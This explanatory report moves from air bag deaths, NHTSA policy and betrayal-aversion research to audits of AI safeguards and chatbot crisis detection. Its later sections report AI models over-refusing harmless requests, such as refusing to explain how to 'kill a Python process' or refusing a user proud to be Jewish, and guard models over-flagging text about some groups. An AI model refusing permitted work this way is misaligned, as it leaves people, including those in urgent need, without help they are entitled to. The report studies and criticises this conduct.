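The share of children aged 8 to 12 riding in the back seat barely changed. The survey of parents could not have shown this because it covered only children up to eight. Parents may also have given the answer they thought they should. Only 1% said they carried infants in the front seat, yet 8% of children under four in the crash records were sitting there. The two figures are not directly comparable, since they cover different ages and some of the crashed vehicles would have had no back seat.

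NHTSA had seen signs of the problem with older children in June 1997, when it held nine discussion groups with parents, short adults and older adults. Many participants did not know that the advice to sit in the back applied to every child up to 12. Older children may also be better at persuading their parents to let them sit in front. In the Insurance Institute's August 1997 survey, 137 owners said they carried children in front of an air bag. Only about a fifth gave a reason such as a full back seat, and more than half of the others said that the child wanted to sit there or that they wanted the child beside them.

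Between 1995 and 2001, deaths caused by air bags fell by about two-thirds among children under 4 and by half among those aged 4 to 7, but only slightly among those aged 8 to 12. This closely matches the changes in seating, but NHTSA had confirmed only eight child deaths for 1995, and manufacturers made the bags gentler during the same period. Kahane found a 60% fall in the rate of child deaths from first-generation bags, which is better evidence that behavior mattered because the design of those bags did not change. It does not show how much of the improvement came from the campaign and how much from news reports or new laws.

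The publicity about air bag deaths may also have had a harmful effect. By mid-July 1997, five of the last seven children aged 1 to 12 killed by air bags had been sitting on a front passenger's lap. NHTSA could not tell whether this was chance or a response to the publicity.

### The 2024 proposal

By 2015–2017, NHTSA was receiving only about 58 requests a year for off switches and seven for disconnection. Its rule allowed off switches only in vehicles made before September 2015, but it kept approving them for newer vehicles by choosing not to enforce the ban.

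A proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's daily journal of rules and notices, would remove the 2015 cutoff. NHTSA had expected advanced air bags to make off switches unnecessary, but it now thinks a few people will need the switches indefinitely because the bags cannot detect every risk. Drivers who cannot sit far enough back, or who have certain medical conditions, would still qualify for a switch.

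Children aged 1 to 12 would no longer qualify in vehicles with advanced air bags, because NHTSA knew of no child that age killed by one. Infants in rear-facing seats would qualify only if the vehicle's bag inflates gently for them instead of switching off. NHTSA said it had less experience with bags that inflate gently, and an infant in a rear-facing seat is always very close to the bag.

The proposal would also put the informal process for disconnecting air bags into the rules and require applicants to explain why a switch would not be enough. It would create a separate request form for police and emergency vehicles, because equipment mounted inside them could injure someone if the air bag opened. Because there were so few requests, NHTSA valued the safety benefit of narrowing eligibility at less than $10,000 a year.

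The proposal does not appear to have taken effect. In early 2026, an online tracker of federal rules listed no final version of NHTSA's *Make Inoperative Exemptions; Retrofit Air Bag On-Off Switches and Air Bag Deactivations*. Later that year, NHTSA announced it would seek approval to bring back a revised version of the switch request form. It had asked for public comments on the form in July 2025 and received none.

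## Public response to deaths caused by a safety device

After a year of news reports about children killed in minor crashes, NHTSA received 11,838 letters asking it to let a shop disconnect an air bag. NHTSA had known about some air bag deaths since 1991 and was already worried then about how the public would react.

In October 1991, NHTSA staff met engineers from General Motors, Ford and Chrysler in Detroit. NHTSA knew of about half a dozen people whom air bags had apparently killed in low-speed crashes, and General Motors thought the number could reach 200 a year once air bags were in wide use. According to a memo about the meeting, quoted by Orlando Weekly, a Florida newspaper that investigated the deaths in 1999, the carmakers shared NHTSA's concern that "bad press on these few cases" could damage the public's view of air bags. Five days later, Congress held a hearing on making air bags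 compulsory, and nobody told lawmakers about the deaths. The fear of losing public support, which had been a reason to keep quiet in 1991, was one of the reasons NHTSA gave in 1997 for making air bags less dangerous.

### What public pressure achieved

In 1972, Ford put passenger air bags in a test fleet of 1,000 cars. A dashboard label reserved the front passenger seat for healthy people over five feet tall. According to Orlando Weekly, NHTSA chose a much vaguer label for 1994 models, although Chrysler had asked for a stronger one.

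In October 1995, Robert Sanders, a Baltimore lawyer, ran a red light while tuning the radio of his Dodge Caravan and hit another car at no more than 11 mph. The air bag killed his seven-year-old daughter, Alison, who was wearing her lap belt but had apparently slipped out of the shoulder strap. Within weeks, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, announced that air bags seemed to be killing children. Newspapers across the country then began to report the danger. Sanders later said he might have known to put Alison in the back seat if the crash had happened after those stories appeared.

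Sanders founded Parents for Safer Air Bags, which petitioned NHTSA for stronger warnings in July 1996, the same month USA Today published its investigation "Deadly Air Bags". That November NHTSA ordered labels warning that air bags could kill children aged 12 and under, and the labels became compulsory in February 1997. Air bags had killed 14 children by the time of the first press reports and 38 by the time the labels appeared.

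NHTSA had been saying that the children killed were unbelted or wrongly belted. In October 1996, it concluded for the first time that an air bag had killed a properly belted child in a low-speed crash. The Los Angeles Times (1996) reported that Ricardo Martinez, the head of NHTSA, now thought all children up to 12 should ride in the back. The next month, an air bag decapitated a one-year-old girl in a minor parking-lot collision in Idaho. The Los Angeles Times article *Air-Bag Concerns Heightened After Child Is Decapitated in Fender-Bender* describes many worried parents calling health departments and Volkswagen dealers. One dealer told callers that it could not legally disconnect their air bags. In January, NHTSA proposed lifting that ban.

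The NTSB held a four-day public forum in March 1997, which it said was a response to public concern. Carmakers, insurers, foreign officials and families took part. A woman 5 feet 2 inches tall testified that an air bag had broken her neck even though she was wearing her seat belt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) urged NHTSA to decide quickly whether owners could turn their air bags off and to require crash tests with dummies the size of small women and children. NHTSA issued the switch rule later that year and a rule requiring the new tests in 2000. The depowering rule took effect during the forum, so the forum could not have caused it.

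The campaigners argued that some air bags were much more dangerous than others, but they did not get the recall they wanted. Sanders pointed out, in Multinational Monitor's *Destroy the Dummy, Destroy the Child*, that safer bags open upward along the windshield instead of straight at the passenger. By May 1999, 12 of the 76 children whose deaths NHTSA attributed to air bags had been in Chrysler minivans, while its investigators had found no passenger killed by an air bag in a Honda or a Mercedes. These counts are not adjusted for the number of children carried, and minivans carry a lot of children. But NHTSA's analysis also had a weakness, because when the agency refused in 1996 to investigate the minivans for a defect, it had compared them only with other models in which an air bag had already killed someone.

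At a Senate hearing in May 1998, Martinez said that five of six new vehicles with gentler passenger air bags had passed the old 30 mph test. Sanders took this as proof that some of the earlier bags had been more forceful than the test required. A recall would have covered more than 1.5 million vehicles. NHTSA had agreed to changes in labels, switches and tests for future cars, which cost manufacturers much less than a recall would have.

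Sanders also sued Chrysler, using its advertisements to parents worried about their children's safety as evidence. Chrysler replied that he had run a red light and had not made sure his daughter was properly belted. In another case, a Chrysler engineer testified that the company had done little testing with child dummies, partly because it already knew what would happen and the tests could destroy dummies worth $20,000 to $25,000.

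### Did people turn against air bags?

In March 1997, after more than a year of headlines, the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis found that most Americans still believed air bags saved more children than they killed. Most also thought that children under 12 could safely ride in front of one. These findings suggest that the public was still too confident about the safety of air bags for children.

By contrast, *Air Bag Safety* (Feigenson and Bailis, 2001) found that national newspapers and magazines made air bags look riskier than the data justified. Varying the features of the coverage that created this impression changed readers' attitudes to disconnecting air bags and the damages they would award in a hypothetical lawsuit against a carmaker. The two findings are compatible because a report about a dead child could alarm a driver who had little to fear and still fail to reach a parent with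 a six-year-old in the front seat.

Public Citizen's *Airbag Study Shows Huge Variation in Safety Records* (1997) urged the government to tell people which air bags were the most dangerous, but opposed letting owners turn them off. NHTSA considered public opinion as well as crash data. According to *Air Bags* (Frame and MacPherson, 1998), dealing with the perceptions of consumers and the news media was a major concern for the agency as it prepared the switch rule.

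None of these sources measured support for air bags both before and after the publicity, so they cannot show how far support fell. The used-car market offers some evidence of what people thought afterward. Economists who studied data from the 1990s and early 2000s estimated that the typical buyer valued air bags highly but that a sizable minority would have preferred a car without them, probably because they distrusted the technology. The estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with the earlier surveys, in which many owners wanted a switch even for the driver's air bag, though it saved far more people than it killed.

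### Choosing the more dangerous car

First-generation passenger air bags raised children's risk of death, so parents had a good reason to want them disconnected. It is harder to explain why so many drivers wanted an off switch. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler, who studies law and decision-making, and Andrew Gershoff, a marketing professor, proposed betrayal aversion as an explanation, meaning a special dislike of being harmed by the thing meant to protect you.

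*The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes studies of betrayal by people. Participants saw treason as a greater betrayal when a military officer committed it than when an orchestra conductor did. They also wanted harsher punishment for criminals whose job was to prevent the harm, such as a day care worker who abuses a child.

Koehler and Gershoff then asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, the driver of Car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. The driver of Car B had a 1% chance of dying from the impact and a 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of Car A would die, compared with 101 drivers of Car B, one of them because of the air bag. More than two-thirds of participants chose Car A. When the choice was only between a 2% risk and a 1.01% risk, people chose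 the lower one, so they had not misunderstood the arithmetic. Koehler and Gershoff ran similar tests with vaccines and smoke alarms.

Car A is the better choice only for someone who thinks a death from the air bag is more than 100 times as bad as a death from the crash. Under NHTSA's most pessimistic forecast, a factor of only about five would justify depowering air bags. Most participants probably just ruled out the car whose air bag could kill them, without weighing the two kinds of death. Their choice was also hypothetical, while real owners had to pay for a switch, and few bought one.

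In Gershoff and Koehler (2011), in *Safety First?*, five further studies looked at what makes the effect weaker or stronger. More people chose the safer product in each of these situations:

- the harm came from something the product failed to do, not from something it did
- the product came with positive images
- a graphic showed the size of the risks
- people were choosing for someone else

In the fifth study, people who scored high on a test of intuitive thinking were the most likely to avoid the safer product, according to the ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*. Newsday describes another variation, in which participants learned that the extra 0.01% risk came from outside factors that might make the air bag open more forcefully. Most then chose the safer car, although the bag was just as likely to kill them.

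The graphics are the most promising of these for a regulator because they change people's choices by helping them understand the numbers, whereas positive images could sell a dangerous product as well as a safe one. The result on choosing for someone else suggests that officials may be less prone to betrayal aversion than the people they protect. But in vaccine experiments, many parents accepted a higher risk to their child from a disease to avoid a lower risk from the vaccine, so choosing for someone else does not reliably prevent betrayal aversion.

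If the distinction between acting and failing to act also affects how people judge AI, they may react more strongly to some safeguards than to others. For example, an alert sent to an abusive father might cause more outrage than a refusal to help a parent whose toddler has swallowed poison, even if the refusal did as much damage, because the alert is an act and the refusal is a failure to act.

### Betrayal by a person

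Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) tested betrayal aversion with real money in experiments with 833 students in six countries. In one game, the first player could take a safe 10 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each of them 15 points, or take 22 and leave the first player with 8. The researchers asked first players how likely sharing had to be for them to let the second player decide.

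Other first players answered the same question about a game in which a lottery decided the result. The second player received the same payments in both games, so concern about that person's winnings could not explain a difference between them. On average, first players wanted at least a 40% chance of the good result when a lottery decided and at least 55% when a person did.

| Country | Extra chance wanted from a person (percentage points) |
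|---|---|
| Oman | 25 |
| United States | 22 |
| Turkey | 16 |
| Switzerland | 11 |
| China | 9 |
| Brazil | 8 |

Bohnet and colleagues count the gap as significant in the first four countries, though Switzerland's is significant only at the looser 10% level, not the usual 5%.

Their model shows how strong the aversion is. Score the good result as 1, the bad result as 0 and the safe option as *s*, and let *b* be the added pain of being betrayed. With a lottery, a player is willing to take the risk once the chance *p* of the good result reaches *s*. With a person, the player needs

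*p* − (1 − *p*)*b* = *s*

Putting in the averages, *s* = 0.40 and *p* = 0.55, gives *b* = 0.15 ÷ 0.45, or about a third. Losing to a cheat therefore felt about 1.3 times as bad as losing to chance. That is a very mild preference compared with the factor of 100 in the air bag experiment, even though a cheat, unlike an air bag, intends the harm.

Later experiments give mixed support. Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, note that a general dislike of losses could have affected earlier results. Their experiment kept the chance of betrayal the same and varied only whether players could find out they had been betrayed. Players invested about a third less when they could find out.

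Aimone, Ball and King-Casas had each of 56 students play against both a person and a lottery. Twenty-five wanted better odds from the person than from the lottery, 18 wanted the reverse, and 13 treated them alike. The average gap was only 4.1 points. A split of 25 to 18 could easily be chance, so the study is weaker evidence of betrayal aversion than its averages suggest. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a 2019 review, describes a brain-imaging experiment in which players trusted a computer 63% of the time and a person 49%, but the difference came mainly from men. The review also cites contrary evidence from an experiment by Fetchenhauer and Dunning.

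All these games test trust between people, so they cannot show whether the much larger effect Koehler and Gershoff found with air bags would replicate.

### A mistake or a reasonable demand?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the people who chose Car A made a mistake by following the rule of thumb that betrayals of trust should be punished and not rewarded. The rule works well for babysitters and security guards, whose betrayals do extra damage because the victims find it hard to trust anyone afterward. But an air bag is a product, and Sunstein thinks people should choose it if it makes them safer overall.

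Koehler and Gershoff replied that an air bag that kills someone can do some of the same extra damage. The victim's family may stop trusting carmakers and safety agencies, and other people may feel more vulnerable. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to avoid betrayal no matter how much risk that added, but they did not think that accepting some added risk to avoid it proves that people have made an error.

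Sunstein replied that people who choose Car A to preserve everyone's trust would have to be extraordinarily altruistic, since they double their own risk of death. He also argued that the defense is circular, because the distrust and distress that follow an air bag death themselves result from betrayal aversion.

The charge of circularity is weaker if betrayal aversion has benefits of its own. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, an earlier study by Aimone and Houser, players were more likely to repay trust when their partners could be hurt by a betrayal. Betrayal aversion made people warier of trusting, but it also made others more trustworthy. An air bag manufacturer can respond to disapproval in the same way, which supports suing or fining a company that sells a needlessly dangerous air bag. It does not support driving without an air bag, which endangers the driver and has little effect on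 the company.

Punishing a company for injuries can lead to more harm. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for injuries caused by vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would push the company to make a safer product. In another, it would probably lead the company to withdraw the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both. If the public reacts to AI companies the same way, a company may do better to remove a useful feature than to improve it.

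Sunstein predicted in 2005 that people choosing for friends or relatives would show much the same aversion as people choosing for themselves. He was probably wrong, since people choosing for others showed less in Gershoff and Koehler's later study. That result fits his view that emotion plays a part, because people might well feel less emotion when choosing for someone else. Koehler and Gershoff's point about the loss of trust is still a reason for a regulator to take deaths caused by a safety device especially seriously, but it can't justify a factor of 100.

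### Driverless cars and other AI

Driverless cars that crash less often than human drivers will still kill some people whom human drivers would not have. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews evidence that people will accept driverless cars only if they are much safer than human drivers. Most people think they drive better than average, so they are not impressed by a car that is safer than the average driver. Pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer most from other people's driving, viewed driverless cars more favorably than regular drivers did.

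Three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants traced people's reluctance to this overconfidence and to algorithm aversion, a general distrust of decisions made by machines. Both biases were hard to overcome. Neither requires a feeling of betrayal, so a demand for very safe driverless cars is not by itself evidence of betrayal aversion. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of how judges treat driverless cars, lists six possible biases against the cars, including betrayal aversion, algorithm aversion and hostility to corporations.

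People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In one experiment on self-driving cars, people seemed averse to AI when asked directly, but not when researchers inferred their preferences. The direct answers partly reflected what participants thought society wanted.

Recent studies of other kinds of AI come closer to measuring betrayal. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants decided whether to use a personalized AI service that might leak their data. Those who used it reported feeling less betrayed by a possible leak than those who declined. This could mean that people who dread betrayal avoid AI, but the betrayal score may have measured regret as much as betrayal. It included a question about having made a mistake, and the same difference appeared when a neutral lottery replaced the leak.

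*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) describes interviews about a fictional AI that tells its user, after many years, that it has been using their information to improve itself and increase profits. The researchers wrote the story as a case of betrayal, but six participants thought the behavior was good, six thought it was bad and 15 had mixed feelings. None described it as disloyal, and five said the user should have known better. People may expect less loyalty from a chatbot than from an air bag, though nobody in the story was physically hurt.

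Neither study gave people the choice that Koehler and Gershoff did, between a product that occasionally causes a death and one that never does but leaves a higher overall risk of dying, so there is still no direct evidence on AI safeguards. A test could offer people a human-driven car with a 2% risk of death and a driverless car with a 1.01% risk, where the driverless car itself causes the extra 0.01%. To separate betrayal aversion from a general distrust of machines, the test would need a second version with the same risks, in which the extra 0.01% has an outside cause, such as other drivers.

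## Controlled audits: whom AI filters and refusals affect most

NHTSA learned from crashes whom air bags killed, but researchers can test an AI safeguard before anyone gets hurt. They send a model the same request many times, changing only one detail, and count how often it refuses each version. For example, they might ask for a joke about French people and a joke about Mexican people. If the model refuses the second far more often over hundreds of such pairs, the nationality is almost certainly the reason. In other audits, researchers vary the user's claimed identity, dialect, or language.

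A high refusal rate can protect a group if the requests are for insults about it, but refusing harmless requests deprives users of help. Those users may not belong to the group. An audit has to vary who is asking to find out whether people from a group get worse service, and few audits do this.

### Requests about a group

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 hostile requests and replaced the target of each with a blank. They filled each blank with 41 nationalities, religions, genders and sexual orientations in turn, then sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

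The models were most likely to refuse attacks on Mexicans, transgender people, Jews and Muslims, and least likely to refuse attacks on Americans, Canadians, French people, men and Taoists. The one exception was GPT-4o, which refused attacks on different genders at about the same rate. When a request combined a group with a high refusal rate and one with a low rate, as in "Mexican men", the refusal rate was usually close to the higher one.

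Here the safeguard works less well for the groups with low refusal rates. Khorramrouz and Levy think it should judge a request by its content, not by the group named. But the same joke may do more damage to a persecuted minority than to the French, so equal refusal rates are not obviously right. The audit cannot settle this because it did not measure how harmful each answer was.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, also looked at harmless requests. They ran 21 publicly downloadable models on four public collections of prompts and used other language models to classify the more than 7.1 million responses. In the largest collection, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that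 its answer might seem discriminatory.

The prompts in this collection are not matched, and some groups have a larger share of toxic ones. Suppose a model refuses 40% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention, and that 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic, compared with 40% for group B. The model will refuse 28% of the prompts about A and 22% of those about B, although it treats the groups identically. To correct for this, Al Hasan and Biswas calculated each group's refusal rates for toxic and harmless prompts separately, then combined them using the same proportions for every group. In the example, weighting the two rates equally would give both groups a refusal rate of 25%.

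The correction changed a group's refusal rate by at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. By the paper's formula, these figures measure how much the mix of prompts had distorted the raw rates, although a caption in the paper describes them as unequal treatment that remained after the correction. The figures of 16.3% and 11.5% don't need the correction, since they cover only harmless prompts. But harmless prompts about Jews may differ from the others in more than the group mentioned, such as by referring to persecution more often, so this is weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

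Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures support this mainly for Airavata, an Indian model that gave unsafe answers to 9% of toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% of toxic prompts overall. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave unsafe answers less often for mental disability than for any other group.

### Refusing more without being safer

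A developer might argue that refusing some harmless requests is necessary to stop harmful ones. We can check this with the same audit, which included a collection of prompts that sound dangerous, most of which are harmless.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
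| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still answered many of the harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), although with so few models a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Qwen's results suggest that Llama's developers could have avoided most of its wrongful refusals without causing it to answer more harmful requests.

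The refusal figures are more reliable than those for unsafe answers. Two language models from different companies classified the responses, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for unsafe answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate of unsafe answers was 0.11% from one classifier and 1.12% from the other.

Audits also go out of date. Llama 2 refused 6.6% of the harmless prompts in the collection about groups, Llama 3 refused 17.1% and Llama 3.1 refused 8.6%, although Al Hasan and Biswas describe refusal behavior as stable within a family of models. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both audits, so the figures show what can go wrong but not how current chatbots behave.

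### Filters that users never see

Developers use safeguards called pretraining filters to remove unwanted text from the web pages a model will learn from. If a filter removes too much text about a group, nobody sees a refusal, but the model learns less about those people.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four of these filters and three guard models, which are classifiers for chatbots. The audit used sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. The table shows how often the three guard models and one filter, a list of sexual words, flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

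| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. They do not mean that developers delete three-quarters of web content about transgender people. The sentences also differ in more than the group they mention. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, but the list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, many of which probably came from sexual websites. Changing only the group in each sentence would show how much of the gap is due to the group itself.

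Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged. One filter had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts, and a student worried that removing it would deprive people of health information. The 500 sentences were chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages are not general error rates. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences.

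### Users from a group

Evidence about users themselves is more limited. Khorramrouz and Levy cite two 2024 studies that tested whether models wrongly refuse questions depending on who seems to be asking. The titles give some idea of the results. Li and colleagues called theirs *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, after supporters of an American football team, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported that poor performance "disproportionately impacts vulnerable users". Real users often don't say who they are, so a test with stated identities may miss cases in which a model reacts to subtler clues, such as writing style.

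Studies of dialect between 2019 and 2024 found racial bias in hate-speech detectors. They also found that detectors did worst on text by the communities they were meant to protect, partly because they misread slurs that gender-queer writers had reclaimed. Stranisci and colleagues have since shown that newer guard models flag mentions of transgender people more often, but they studied whom a sentence was about, not how its author wrote. None of the three audits varied the user's dialect, so they don't show whether today's chatbots have the same fault.

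### How people experience a refusal

How a model refuses also matters to users. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to play someone questioning a chatbot. Half the time the person had a harmless motive, such as collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and half the time a malicious one, such as finding jokes to offend people with. Each person rated eight prepared answers from 1 to 7, giving 3,840 ratings in all.

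| Type of answer | Helpful | Open about what it would disclose | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Vague, general answer | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Plain refusal | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

The ratings depended most on whether the answer matched what the person expected the chatbot to share. The person's motive made little difference. Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer, which gives general information without usable details. They found that nine language models rarely used it, and that the systems that developers use to score answers during training often ranked it last.

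But the vague answer has a serious drawback. It never says that anything is missing, yet participants rated it about as open as a refusal that gave a reason. Someone collecting jokes loses little by being misled this way, but a parent whose toddler has swallowed something could lose time, because a plain refusal at least makes it obvious that they need to ask someone else. A general answer that said what it left out might combine the advantages of both, but the study did not include one.

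### One safety instruction in 16 languages

People who use a chatbot in a language its developers did not test are another group that can be identified in advance. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), a set of four studies by a psychiatrist, tested whether the same safety instruction works in different languages. In each simulation, ten AI characters lived in a residential facility under an authority figure who gradually introduced sexual coercion and punished those who resisted. Some, all or none of the characters were instructed to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

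Fukui scored each conversation with an index that rose with sexual words and private thoughts and fell with protective statements. In English, the average score fell from 1.27 when no character had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. In a larger study of 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, the instruction worked as intended in eight languages and had no effect or made the score worse in the other eight.

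Fukui's explanation is that the instruction produced a different kind of protection in each language. In Japanese, about 89% of protective statements were appeals to group harmony, which did nothing to stop the coercion. In English, 41% were, and characters more often defended a particular person or proposed changing the rules.

The index is open to question because it treats private thoughts as a sign of withdrawal, although a character might be privately deciding to resist. It also relies on keyword lists, so a character who objects to a sexual demand in explicit terms could raise the score. When the authority figure demanded forced intimacy, characters with the instruction refused 74% of the time in Japanese and 37% in English. Someone who counted only refusals at that point would have concluded that the instruction worked better in Japanese.

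The comparison of English and Japanese was exploratory, with 15 simulations per condition, and the reversal in Japanese did not appear in every model that Fukui tested later. The instruction was in English whatever language the characters spoke, which may have affected the results. No real users took part, so the studies cannot show that Japanese speakers are less safe, but they give developers a reason not to assume that a safeguard tested in English will work in other languages.

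### Why no general filter can be perfect

Better engineering could reduce many of these errors. In November 2026, however, Amer, Kinczel and Long, in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, proved that for some rules no filter can eliminate them. They consider a model that can produce any possible text, and a guard, meaning a program that passes or blocks each output. A perfect guard would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. The argument runs as follows:

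1. Take a rule such as "never output a program that would delete the user's files", and suppose that a perfect guard for it exists.
2. The guard could then judge any program at all. Since the model can produce every text, a search through its prompts and random choices will eventually find a way to make it produce that program, and the guard will pass or block it.
3. Now pick any program, P. Write a second program that simulates P without letting it touch anything, and that deletes the user's files if P ever finishes. The second program breaks the rule if, and only if, P finishes.
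4. By judging the second program, the guard would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no method can do this for every program, so the perfect guard cannot exist.

A guard for such a rule must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, engineers could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

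Infinitely many wrongly blocked texts can still be a tiny share of what people ask for. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, even one in a million, some guard blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs no more often than that. But there is no general method for building such a guard. The proof also doesn't cover every rule or system. A program can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly. If outputs have a maximum length, as they do in real chatbots, a perfect guard exists in principle, although again there is no general method for building it. A monitor that watches a program run can block each attempt to delete a file without predicting it.

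A company therefore can't use the proof to excuse a particular error rate. Anthropic's 85% cut in Fable's biology blocks suggests that much over-blocking has more ordinary causes. The proof also doesn't show whom the errors harm. Amer and colleagues recommend that policies specify which errors are acceptable, how often and under what conditions of use. They also point out that a blocked output might contain a warning or a remedy, so a developer can't assume that blocking more is safer.

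### From refusals to injuries

A single average score can hide how a safeguard affects particular groups. Llama 3.1 8B's average rate was 8.6%, but its rate for prompts about Jews was 16.3%. Regulators created a similar problem when they tested air bags only on a dummy the size of an average man. Those tests left out children altogether, whereas an average includes every group, but the remedy is similar in both cases, which is to test and report each group separately.

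An audit can only compare the groups its designers thought of. These audits mostly used categories from research on discrimination, such as religion, nationality and gender. Many of the people whom AI safeguards might injure belong to groups defined by their situation or work, such as parents dealing with a poisoning, patients with a worrying test result, or virologists, and none of the audits measured refusal rates for these groups.

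Even a perfect count of refusals would not be a count of injuries. The audits have nothing like NHTSA's conversion of the force on a dummy's neck into a probability of death. Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, and an audit counts that the same as a refusal to say what to do about swallowed bleach. A rough estimate of the injuries would be

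injuries = requests × refusal rate × share who find no help elsewhere × added risk of injury without help

An audit measures only the refusal rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 16% of one group's requests and 8% of another's, and that both groups make the same number of equally urgent requests. If 5% of refused users in the first group and 50% in the second find no help elsewhere, the second group will suffer five times as many injuries despite having half the refusal rate. Companies can see how many requests they receive and whether a user rephrases or leaves, but they would have to ask the users who left to learn whether they found help.

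## Deployed crisis responses and age limits: tests, company figures and user accounts

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, assuming 900 million users. The story is about a woman who told only the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before she died. When nobody else knows, a safeguard in the chatbot may be the only way to get someone help. But it also screens the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who are in no danger.

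### How a chatbot detects danger and what happens next

Clinicians judge suicide risk partly from a person's history. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a guide for Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), past attempts and self-harm are the best predictors, but most AI systems have no access to that history. They rely on what the person types, and people often express despair indirectly, for example by calling themselves a burden.

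*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, detects users at risk. One program compares each message with patterns learned from real users' messages. Its makers set it to miss as little as possible, so it also flags many harmless messages. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and dismisses those that show no real risk. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The banner can appear while the chatbot continues the conversation normally, for instance when someone mentions a suicide attempt from years ago.

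Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies. OpenAI says such models follow its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI later added "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk forward through a conversation, because danger may become clear only over many messages.

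If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, a flagged conversation can lead to human review and then an alert to the parent. In July 2026, OpenAI extended these alerts to cases where it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats. But human review is slow. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read.

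OpenAI has also changed its position on emergency services. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. When it launched parental controls the next month, The Decoder reported that the warning system would alert parents or, if necessary, emergency services.

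### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 conversations involve real danger, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The two accuracy figures are invented.

| | Real danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

The detector raises 11,335 alarms, and only 12% of them are real. Its error rate on harmless conversations is low, but there are so many of these conversations that most alarms are false.

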